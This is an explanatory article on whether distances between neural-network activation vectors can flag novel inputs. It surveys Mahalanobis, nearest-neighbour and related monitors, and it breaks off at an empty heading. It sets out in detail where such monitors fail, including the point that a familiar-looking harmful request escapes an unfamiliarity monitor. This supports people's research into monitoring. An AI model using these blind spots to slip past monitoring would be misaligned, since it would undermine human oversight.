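# Do distances in neural network activation space track meaningful novelty?

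## What does it mean for a distance inside a network to track novelty?

Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, work best on inputs that resemble the examples they learned from. They can fail without warning on other inputs, so engineers often pair a network with a monitor, a smaller program that flags unfamiliar inputs. Many monitors take the list of numbers computed inside the network for a new input, measure its distance from the lists for familiar inputs, and flag the new input if the distance is large.

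Research on such monitors goes by names including anomaly detection, novelty detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) brings five of these fields into one framework because each starts with a set of normal data and looks for inputs that do not belong to it. Studies define "not belonging" differently, and a distance that works for one definition may be useless for another.

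### Layers and activation vectors

A network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation vector or, in image classifiers, often the input's features. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels enters the network as 196,608 numbers, and a late layer may condense it to 512 or 2,048. Each activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, so a dataset forms a cloud of points.

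Researchers expect two pictures of cats to land close together in this cloud, and a cat and a car to land far apart (Maiorca, 2026, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*). The last step of a classifier can usually draw only flat boundaries between classes, so training makes the earlier layers gather the pictures of each class and push the classes apart. In raw pixels, by contrast, two photographs with similar backgrounds can be close even when the objects in front differ completely, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out.

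Language models show a similar order. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted an OpenAI text model's vectors for English colour names and found that they form a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order. Modell and colleagues still call the meaning of distance in these spaces an open question. Their theory relates the distance between two concepts to length along the curve, whereas a monitor usually measures in a straight line, which can cut across a bend.

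Distances between activation vectors also depend on the units of each coordinate. If an engineer multiplies one coordinate of every activation vector by ten and divides the matching weights in the next layer by ten, the network's outputs stay the same but the distances change. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that common similarity measures depend on the choice of coordinates even when the encoded information does not. A distance of 7.3 is therefore informative only when compared with the distances that familiar inputs produce in the same layer of the same network.

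What would it take for such a distance to be meaningful? Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give a precise condition. Write h(x) for the activation vector of input x, and d(x, x′) for a distance between two inputs that reflects their meaning, such as how much two sentences differ in sense. Then there should be two positive constants, L₁ below 1 and L₂ above 1, such that for every pair of inputs

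L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′).

The right-hand inequality prevents large changes in the activation vector when the input changes in a way that does not matter, such as faint noise in the pixels. The left-hand inequality ensures that the vector moves when the input changes in a way that does matter. Liu and colleagues stress that ordinary training guarantees neither. The condition also does not specify d, so somebody has to decide which differences between inputs matter, and most of the disagreement about these monitors is about that decision.

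### From a distance to an alarm

To build a monitor, an engineer runs normal examples, the reference data, through the network and stores their activation vectors or a summary of them. A scoring rule then turns each new input's activation vector into a score, such as its distance to the closest stored vectors (the next section gives the formulas). If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

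The scheme depends on the assumption, stated in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), that anomalous inputs lie relatively far from normal ones. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that a high share of normal data, typically 95%, passes. This requires no examples of anomalies, which is convenient because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. But a 95% threshold flags one normal input in twenty by design. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, the monitor produces about fifty false alarms for every anomaly, whether or not it catches the anomaly.

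Two measures dominate the literature, and a small count shows what they capture. Take 100 normal and 100 anomalous inputs and score them all.

- FPR95 is the share of anomalous inputs that the monitor accepts as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. If 95 normal inputs pass and 30 anomalous inputs pass with them, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. Pair every anomalous input with every normal one, which gives 10,000 pairs, and count the pairs in which the anomalous input has the higher score. If there are 9,000, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

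Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently. Suppose each is tested on 100 anomalies and 100 normal inputs. The first scores 90 anomalies above every normal input and the other 10 below every normal input. The anomaly scores higher in 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. A threshold that lets 95 normal inputs through also lets through the 10 low-scoring anomalies, so FPR95 is 10%. The second monitor scores every anomaly above the same 90 normal inputs and below the other 10. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but a threshold that lets 95 normal inputs through also lets through all 100 anomalies, so FPR95 is 100%.

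Papers also differ in which group they count as "positive", which affects comparisons of FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses FPR95 as defined here. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats anomalies as the positive class, so its similarly named metric is the share of normal inputs that the monitor wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. The choice does not affect AUROC.

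### Four meanings of "novel"

In statistical terms, an input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the reference data. Researchers disagree about how different the source has to be. Zhang and colleagues require nearly all of the new source's probability to fall where the reference source has practically none, as with pictures of cars compared with a collection of animal pictures. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) counts any difference between the two distributions, such as when a company moves a pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians. Every image from the new country could have appeared in training, so no score computed on one image at a time can reveal the change. Conversely, a rare input can look odd and still come from the reference source.

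An input is **new in kind to a person** if someone who knows the reference data would call it a different sort of thing. That depends on how finely the person sorts things into categories. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, met this problem when they assembled pictures of objects outside the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard image collection. "Frozen dessert" is nominally a separate class from "ice cream", and people confuse violas with violins unless they see the two side by side. They also describe a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, but the classifier may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case the cat falls under a category it already has.

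**Outside what the model handles correctly.** *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer matches the truth. Unlike the two meanings above, scope depends on the particular model, so retraining the network changes it. To show how poorly scope matches "different source", the paper brightens a set of test photographs step by step. The classifier's accuracy was about 94% on the originals, 80% at the second level of brightness and 38% at the fourth. These figures don't identify a point where the photographs stop being in-distribution. The classifier still labelled some of the brightest photographs correctly and mislabelled some of the originals.

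An input is **dangerous** if the system's response to it can cause harm, which depends on how the system is used. Mislabelling an animal in a holiday album is harmless, but a delivery drone that fails to detect a pedestrian could seriously injure someone. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines novelty and harm separately. An input is novel if its dissimilarity to everything in past experience exceeds a threshold. Harm is measured by regret, which is how much worse the agent did than the best available action. The paper's test case is a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright. Moderate changes to gravity are novel but don't reduce a good controller's performance, whereas an unexpected sideways force ruins it. Regret can be computed only after the fact, which makes it a poor basis for warnings.

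The table gives at least one case in which each pair of meanings comes apart.

| Input | Different source? | New in kind? | Mishandled by the model? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred photograph of a dog; the classifier learned from sharp ones and still answers "dog" | Yes | No | No | No |
| A clear photograph of a pangolin in a holiday album; the sorting software knows only cats and dogs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
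| A cat; the classifier learned dogs and vehicles, and its user needs only "animal" or "vehicle" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary pedestrian in daylight, whom a drone's detector misses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A request for a phishing email, worded like many others in a chatbot's logs | No | No | Depends on the standard | Yes |

The phishing request is the hardest of these to classify because it depends on what "correct" means. The chatbot may give a fluent and accurate reply, but that is an error if the correct response is to refuse. The request is familiar under either definition, so a monitor that measures only unfamiliarity has no basis for flagging it.

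### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far OOD

Image researchers usually sort changes of source into two types. In a semantic shift, the new data contain classes that were absent from training. In a covariate shift, familiar kinds of input look different because of blur, darkness or a switch from photographs to sketches, but their correct labels stay the same. A driving system faces a semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle, and a covariate shift when it first sees familiar objects at night. If x is the image and y is its label, a covariate shift changes the distribution p(x) but not p(y | x). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two types as separate axes, since an image can shift along either or both.

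Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues think a good system should recognise a blurry dog as a dog, so an alarm would be a mistake. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* holds that a deployed system also needs a detector for night-time conditions, because its performance is likely to drop there. Both positions are reasonable, for different purposes. Flagging the blurry dog is a false alarm if the aim is to find new kinds of object, but if the aim is to catch errors, whether the alarm is warranted depends on whether the classifier still gets the dog right. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) draws the stricter conclusion that OOD detection without a stated context is too broad to mean anything.

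Benchmarks also grade anomalies by difficulty, from near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the reference data, to far OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it at all. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other specific objects, such as apples and bottles, as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. They found that judging resemblance by meaning no longer worked for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted the anomalous datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near OOD datasets by construction, and this result isn't evidence that their distances reflect resemblance.

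### What evidence would count

The basic test for a *different source* is to score held-out reference data against data from elsewhere and compute the AUROC. Any consistent difference counts, even one that no person would care about, such as a change of camera. The test should cover many alternative sources, and comparing two random halves of the reference data should give an AUROC of about 0.5. When a score fails, either the activation vectors lacked the information or the distance ignored it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, check which with an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors from both groups. No real monitor has such labels, so the oracle gives a rough ceiling on what a distance could achieve.

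A claim about *new kinds* needs tighter control. Pictures of new objects often come from different websites, cameras and selection procedures than the reference pictures, and a score may reflect only those differences. A fair test changes one thing at a time. The score should rise for new classes gathered in the same way as the old ones and stay roughly the same for familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Since people judge some things to be more novel than others, the score should also vary with their judgements of similarity, not just fall on the right side of a threshold.

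Tests on new classes cannot show whether a score tracks *the model's mistakes*, because a classifier has no correct label for an object outside its classes, so every such example is both new and misclassified. A more informative test checks that the score is high for ordinary reference data that the model misclassifies and low for strange inputs that it classifies correctly. The score should also do better than the simplest alternative, the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer and needs no extra computation.

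Testing whether a distance tracks *danger* requires a record of harm that does not depend on the score, such as crashes, failed tasks, or human labels of harmful requests and replies. The record has to include familiar inputs that led to harm and unfamiliar ones that did not. Otherwise, a monitor could appear to detect danger only because all the dangerous examples in the test came from an unusual source.

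## How are distance scores computed, and what besides meaning changes them?

A monitor scores a new input by measuring how far the input's activation vector lies from the reference vectors. Some rules measure from the average of each class, and others from the closest individual examples. Rules also differ in how much they weight each direction, and both choices affect which inputs look strange. In the formulas below, h is the new input's activation vector, and a higher score always means a less familiar input, although many papers reverse the sign.

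### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean (straight-line) distance weights all directions equally. But activation vectors vary widely in some directions and barely at all in others, so a step of the same length can be within the normal range in one direction and far outside it in another. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring each step in units of the reference data's standard deviation in that direction.

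*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied Mahalanobis distance to trained image classifiers. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Run the training images through the classifier and store each image's activation vector from one layer, usually the last one before the output.
2. For each class c, average the vectors to get μ_c.
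3. Subtract from every vector its own class average, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from the differences. It records how far vectors typically spread around their class average in each direction.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class average and keep the smallest:

M(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, has the effect of dividing by the spread in each direction.

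The formula is based on the assumption that the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. If so, the probability of each class given h has exactly the form that a classifier's last layer computes. Other distributions are compatible with the same last layer, so this match doesn't show that a trained classifier's vectors are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues took it as a reason to think they might be, and also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest average vector was about as accurate as using the network itself.

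Lee and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The basic version reached an AUROC of 0.939 and an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 0.899 and 67.5% for the maximum softmax probability. Two refinements together raised the AUROC to 0.991 and lowered the FPR95 to 3.6%. The first slightly changes each input's pixels to reduce its distance, which typically shrinks the distance more for familiar inputs than for anomalies. The second adds up scores from several layers, using weights fitted to validation examples of both normal and anomalous inputs. A monitor for unforeseen inputs has no examples of the anomalies, but they report similar performance when they tuned the method on in-distribution data alone.

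### Relative distance and directions of tiny variance

The Mahalanobis formula is simpler when the axes line up with the reference data's principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. If the new vector differs from the class average by dᵢ along direction i, and the reference data have variance λᵢ along that direction, the squared distance is the sum of dᵢ²/λᵢ over all directions. A direction with very small variance therefore gets a very large weight.

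Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance to counteract this. They fit one more Gaussian, the background, to all the reference vectors regardless of class, with average μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The relative Mahalanobis score is

R(h) = min over c of [(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)].

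A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose activation vectors have three coordinates, and the nearest class has an average of zero and variances of 9, 1 and 0.01, so its standard deviations are 3, 1 and 0.1. The background also has an average of zero, but its variances are 25, 4 and 0.01. It is wider than the class only along the first two coordinates, because the classes have different averages there but the same average along the third.

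| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Squared distance to class | Squared distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 36/9 = 4 | 36/25 = 1.44 | 2.56 |
| (0, 4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16/1 = 16 | 16/4 = 4 | 12 |
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25/0.01 = 25 | 0.25/0.01 = 25 | 0 |

Each measure ranks a different point as the most unusual. A half-unit step along the third coordinate would be hard to see on a plot of the data, but it is five standard deviations, so it dominates the Mahalanobis distance. A step of any size along this coordinate cancels out of the relative score, so the point (0, 0, 50) has a relative score of 0 despite a Mahalanobis distance of 500. The relative score therefore cannot detect an anomaly that appears only in directions where the known classes do not differ.

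Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that low-variance directions can provide most of the signal for detecting anomalies. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512-number activation vectors and split the principal components into the top 9, which account for about 70% of the variance, and the other 503. A simple classifier using only the top 9 was right 94.1% of the time, as good as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it was right 20.5% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. But the other 503 were better for detecting images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 for the top 9. Ignoring class labels and measuring distance from a single overall average gave an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the original score. In this test, the Mahalanobis distance picked up departures in directions that the classifier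 hardly used, rather than doubt about which class an image belonged to.

Ren and colleagues found the opposite for anomalies that resemble the reference data. Their reference was CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, and their anomalies came from CIFAR-10. The anomalies lay farther out only along the 120 directions of largest variance. The remaining directions added about the same amount to every input's score, which obscured the difference. Subtracting the background distance raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. The two findings are compatible because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in many low-level ways, whereas the two CIFAR sets are similar in style.

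The benefit of the relative score also depends on how the network was trained. Ren and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on requests to a virtual assistant, treating requests outside the supported topics as anomalies. With the general-purpose model, the relative score raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After further training on the supported topics, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative score 0.976, perhaps because this training had removed most of the directions that do not separate the topics. In a network that classifies DNA sequences, however, the plain distance's AUROC fell as training continued, from 0.662 after 50,000 steps to 0.531, little better than guessing, after 500,000, while the network's accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

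### Distances to individual examples

A class average is a poor summary if the class has an irregular shape. Sun and colleagues ran a standard statistical test on classifier activations, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. Their nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. It divides each vector by its own length, so that z = h/‖h‖ has length 1, and computes the Euclidean distance from the new vector to every stored one. The score is the k-th smallest of these distances:

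r_k(h) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Ranking stored vectors by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by cosine similarity. A small r_k means that reference vectors are densely packed around the new one, so the score also serves as a rough estimate of probability density.

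On ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 classifier, the average FPR95 across four anomalous datasets was 54.7% for the nearest-neighbour score and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score. The nearest-neighbour score worked just as well with a random 1% of the reference vectors and k reduced to 10. On CIFAR-10 the averages were closer, at 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis, but results varied widely between datasets. The Mahalanobis score failed to flag 9% of house numbers and 84% of photographs of places, compared with 28% and 48% for nearest neighbours. An input can therefore rank as strange under one distance and ordinary under the other, even with the same network and activations.

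The same distance can also mean different things in different parts of activation space, because some classes form tight clusters and others loose ones. The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, accounts for this by comparing the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

- The reachability distance from a to b is the ordinary distance between them or the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger.
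- The local density of a is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from a to its k nearest neighbours.
- The local outlier factor of a is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of a.

A local outlier factor near 1 means that a point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a factor well above 1 marks an outlier. Suppose the reference points lie on a line, with a tight cluster at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and a loose one at 10, 12 and 14, and k is 1. A new point at 1.2 is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, and a new point at 16 is 2 units from its nearest neighbour, so the point at 16 is stranger by nearest-neighbour distance. But its local outlier factor is 1, because gaps of 2 are normal in the loose cluster. The point at 1.2 has a factor of 10, because the gaps in the tight cluster are only 0.1.

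This refinement did worse than plain nearest-neighbour distance when Sun and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10. The local outlier factor had an FPR95 of 40.1% and an AUROC of 0.935, against 11.1% and 0.979 for plain distance. They had trained their classifier with an objective that pulls the members of each class together, which may have left few differences in density to correct for.

Nearest-neighbour distance can also separate points poorly in spaces with many dimensions. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives the example of 50,000 points scattered evenly in a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of them needs sides of about 0.996, since 0.996 multiplied by itself 2,048 times is roughly 10/50,000. A point's neighbourhood then covers almost the whole range of every coordinate,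 and its nearest and farthest points are at nearly the same distance. Real activation vectors are far from evenly scattered, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's nine dominant directions show, so the example overstates the difficulty. Still, when Ghosal and colleagues trained a network to base each class on a subset of its coordinates, the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-100 fell from 47.2% to 31.3%.

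Unusual examples in the reference data can also distort distances. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that reference vectors with extreme coordinates were closer, on average, to near-OOD images than to ordinary ones. They clipped each coordinate of the stored vectors to a typical range, without changing the network. Clipping reduced the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance by 5.65 percentage points on the iNaturalist collection of wildlife photographs.

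### The length of the vector

An activation vector has a direction and a length, and much of a classifier's information about an image is in the direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that a classifier's last layer largely compares angles, so different classes should lie in different directions from the origin. Length can still greatly affect distances. When Sun and colleagues did not divide each vector by its length, the FPR95 of their nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet rose by 61 percentage points. In their network, ordinary images had longer vectors than anomalous ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

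Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a similar fault in the Mahalanobis score. If the vectors of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in a space with a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations largely cancel. Müller and Hein simulated vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier. The simulated lengths varied little, but the real lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. The classes also differed in how much they spread, so a single covariance matrix for all classes fitted them badly.

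One experiment isolated the effect of vector length by rescaling the activation vectors of anomalous images without changing their directions. The images came from NINCO, a dataset of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Ordinary images kept their original vectors. At twice the original length, the monitor flagged every anomaly. At half the length, it accepted them all as normal, as it did a vector of zeros. This explains why Mahalanobis monitors in earlier tests accepted synthetic images such as plain black squares, which produce weak activations and hence short vectors.

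Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance matrix and the distance. This lowered FPR95 for SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The same network was tested on 17 kinds of noise and other synthetic images, with an FPR95 of at least 10% counted as a failure. The original score failed on 10 of them, and the new one failed on none.

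They repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet classifiers and averaged FPR95 over five anomalous datasets. The table gives a selection.

| Classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 36.5% | 31.2% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 55.9% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 46.5% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
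| ViT-B16, "augreg2" training | 55.3% | 47.5% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 72.0% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Dividing by length helped in 41 of the 44 cases. Two of the three exceptions come from a training recipe called augreg, which already produces vectors of nearly equal length, and the third is the standard ResNet-50. The networks in the two ViT-B16 rows have the same architecture and began their final training on ImageNet from the same checkpoint. They differ only in details of that last stage, such as the learning rate. Augreg2 is the slightly more accurate classifier, but its Mahalanobis monitor missed more than twice as many anomalies as the other network's.

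Dividing by length also removed the advantage of the relative score's background subtraction on the two datasets of near OOD images. Before the division, relative Mahalanobis distance averaged 58.8% across the 44 models and the plain version averaged 62.5%, where lower is better. After it, they averaged 53.3% and 52.9%.

Vector length can help to separate anomalies from ordinary inputs in a particular network, but there is no general rule about whether anomalies have longer or shorter vectors. Müller and Hein found that natural anomalous images often had longer vectors than ordinary ones, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues saw, while synthetic noise tended to have shorter ones.

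### The choice of layer

Each layer produces its own vector, so the distance depends on which layer is used. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They pasted a grey square or a white ring at a random position on held-out scans and computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. The squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers, and the rings at a different depth. When they tuned a weighted sum of layers to detect one shape, it got worse at detecting the other.

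The same held for real differences between scans. Anthony and Kamnitsas labelled half of the frontal scans in a large public collection by hand and trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs. In one test, the networks trained on scans without medical devices, and the anomalies were scans showing pacemakers. In another, they trained on men's scans, and the anomalies were women's scans. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 and VGG16, an older design.

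| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Women's scans, ResNet-18 | Women's scans, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Mahalanobis, sum of all layers | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.630 |
| Mahalanobis, sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.667 |
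| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 0.751 | 0.764 | 0.722 | 0.763 |

The last hidden layer, where most monitors measure distance, did little better than guessing, and leaving it out of the sum improved the result in every column. A researcher who looked only at that layer would wrongly conclude that the network had no usable information about pacemakers. The layer probably does poorly because training pushes the last layers to keep only information that separates the known classes. Lee and colleagues had also found that earlier layers often gave better scores for image classifiers.

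The best-layer row is an upper limit, because Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify that layer only by testing on the anomalies. They suggest a more practical design that uses separate detectors at four depths and flags a scan if any of them exceeds its threshold. On pacemakers and women's scans together, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on normal and anomalous scans) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for an optimised weighted sum. The thresholds again came from a search over known anomalies. Adding detectors also increases false alarms. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of normal inputs, together they flag about 18.5%.

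### Too few reference examples

For vectors with 2,048 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. With too few reference examples, the estimated variance in some directions is exactly zero, and the formula would divide by zero. For instance, a thousand vectors from ten classes can vary around their class averages in at most 990 directions, which leaves at least 1,058 with zero estimated variance. This shortage of examples is one reason to pool all the classes into a single matrix, even though their true spreads differ.

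*Igeood* (2022), a paper on a rival detection method, notes that the covariance matrix of hidden activations often has no inverse in practice. Engineers then substitute a pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to every direction in which the reference data did not vary. Moving an activation along such a direction adds nothing to its score, even though the change is unlike anything in the reference data.

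In the worked example, the distance depends heavily on how the variance is estimated, even though the input's meaning stays the same. The point (0, 0, 0.5) has a Mahalanobis distance of 5 when the variance along the third coordinate is 0.01. If a small sample happens to show no variance there, the pseudo-inverse gives a distance of 0. If the sample variance is 0.0001, the distance is 50. A common safeguard is to add a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.1, the distance becomes 1.5, and the point goes from the highest score of the three to the lowest.

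Small samples also make ordinary new inputs look strange. Suppose the vectors are Gaussian with a known average, and an engineer estimates the covariance matrix from n examples with d coordinates each. The examples used for the estimate have an average squared distance of exactly d. For new inputs from the same source, the expected value is d · n/(n − d − 1). With 512 coordinates and 1,000 examples, the average squared distance is about twice as high for new inputs as for the original examples. With 50,000 examples, the difference is 1%. A threshold based on the same examples as the covariance matrix will cause too many false alarms, so engineers should set it on held-out data.

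### Massive activations in language models

A language model computes an activation vector at every layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. In many models, a few coordinates take huge values, called massive activations, at a few positions, especially at the first token. Early layers produce these values, which depend little on what the text is about. They seem to help create "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract much of the model's attention regardless of their content.

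In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variation in the middle layers of ten language models lies along a single direction because of these values. The share was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% in GPT-2, 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 70% in Gemma-2-9B, the lowest of the ten. The average squared Euclidean distance between two randomly chosen vectors is twice their total variance, so each percentage is also that direction's share of the average squared distance between two tokens.

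A single large coordinate can also dominate cosine similarity. Suppose two vectors each have a value of 500 in one coordinate but have nothing else in common, because their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 20. Their cosine similarity is 250,000/250,400, or 0.998, so they look almost identical. Dividing by length, which fixed the problem for the image monitors, doesn't help here because cosine similarity already ignores length. If the large coordinate is instead 500 in one vector and 600 in the other, it contributes 93% of their squared Euclidean distance. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few "rogue" coordinates dominate cosine similarity in language models.

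Massive activations can also make a monitor sensitive to prompt length. Many monitors average the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt. If the first token has a value of 3,000 in one coordinate and the others are near zero there, the average in that coordinate is about 300 for a ten-token prompt and 30 for a hundred-token prompt. The distance between the two prompts then mostly reflects their lengths.

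Leaving out the first token solves the problem only in some models. When Delisle and Tan did so, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. Another option is to remove the dominant direction from every vector, as Delisle and Tan did to stop it from distorting sparse autoencoders. Mahalanobis distance also limits the damage because it divides by the variance, so the dominant direction counts as only one among thousands. But it gives the directions of tiny variance their full weight again, and a coordinate that is near zero for most tokens and enormous for a few is far from Gaussian.

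## Why can a score miss something new?

A distance between activation vectors reflects only the differences that the network has encoded, and those differences must be weighted before anyone knows which ones will matter. Li and colleagues argue from these two limits that better formulas will not make monitors based on such distances reliable, because lying far from the training data in activation space is not the same as coming from a different source. Their third argument, about probability density, applies even to a perfect statistical model of the normal data.

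### Differences the network never learned

Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' activation vectors overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

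The classifier's confidence has the same weakness, because the network computes it from the same vectors. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks, with about as much confidence as it had for real trucks. Confidence can also be low for reasons unrelated to novelty. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, which lowers a classifier's confidence. When the normal images were all of this type, confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD's new objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

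One of their language examples is less persuasive. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions. About 95% of the new pairs passed the usual confidence threshold, the same share as for familiar pairs. But the new pairs pose the same task with the same possible answers. Confidence scores fail here if the aim is to detect a different source, but if BART judges the new pairs correctly, there may be nothing to warn about.

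Li and colleagues use the oracle described earlier, a linear classifier trained on labelled vectors from both groups, to measure how much information is missing. They call its error on held-out images (1 minus its AUROC) irreducible, because no distance can recover information that the vectors lack. With vectors from four ImageNet classifiers, even the oracle could not fully separate normal images from the harder anomalies.

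"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle uses only one layer and a flat boundary. Anthony and Kamnitsas's results on chest X-rays showed that earlier layers can hold information that the last hidden layer has lost. A flat boundary can also miss anomalies that a distance would detect. Suppose normal vectors form two clusters on a line, at −5 and 5, and the anomalies lie at 0. No single cut separates the groups, so a linear classifier does no better than guessing, but the distance to the nearest cluster separates them perfectly.

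### Directions that drown out the signal

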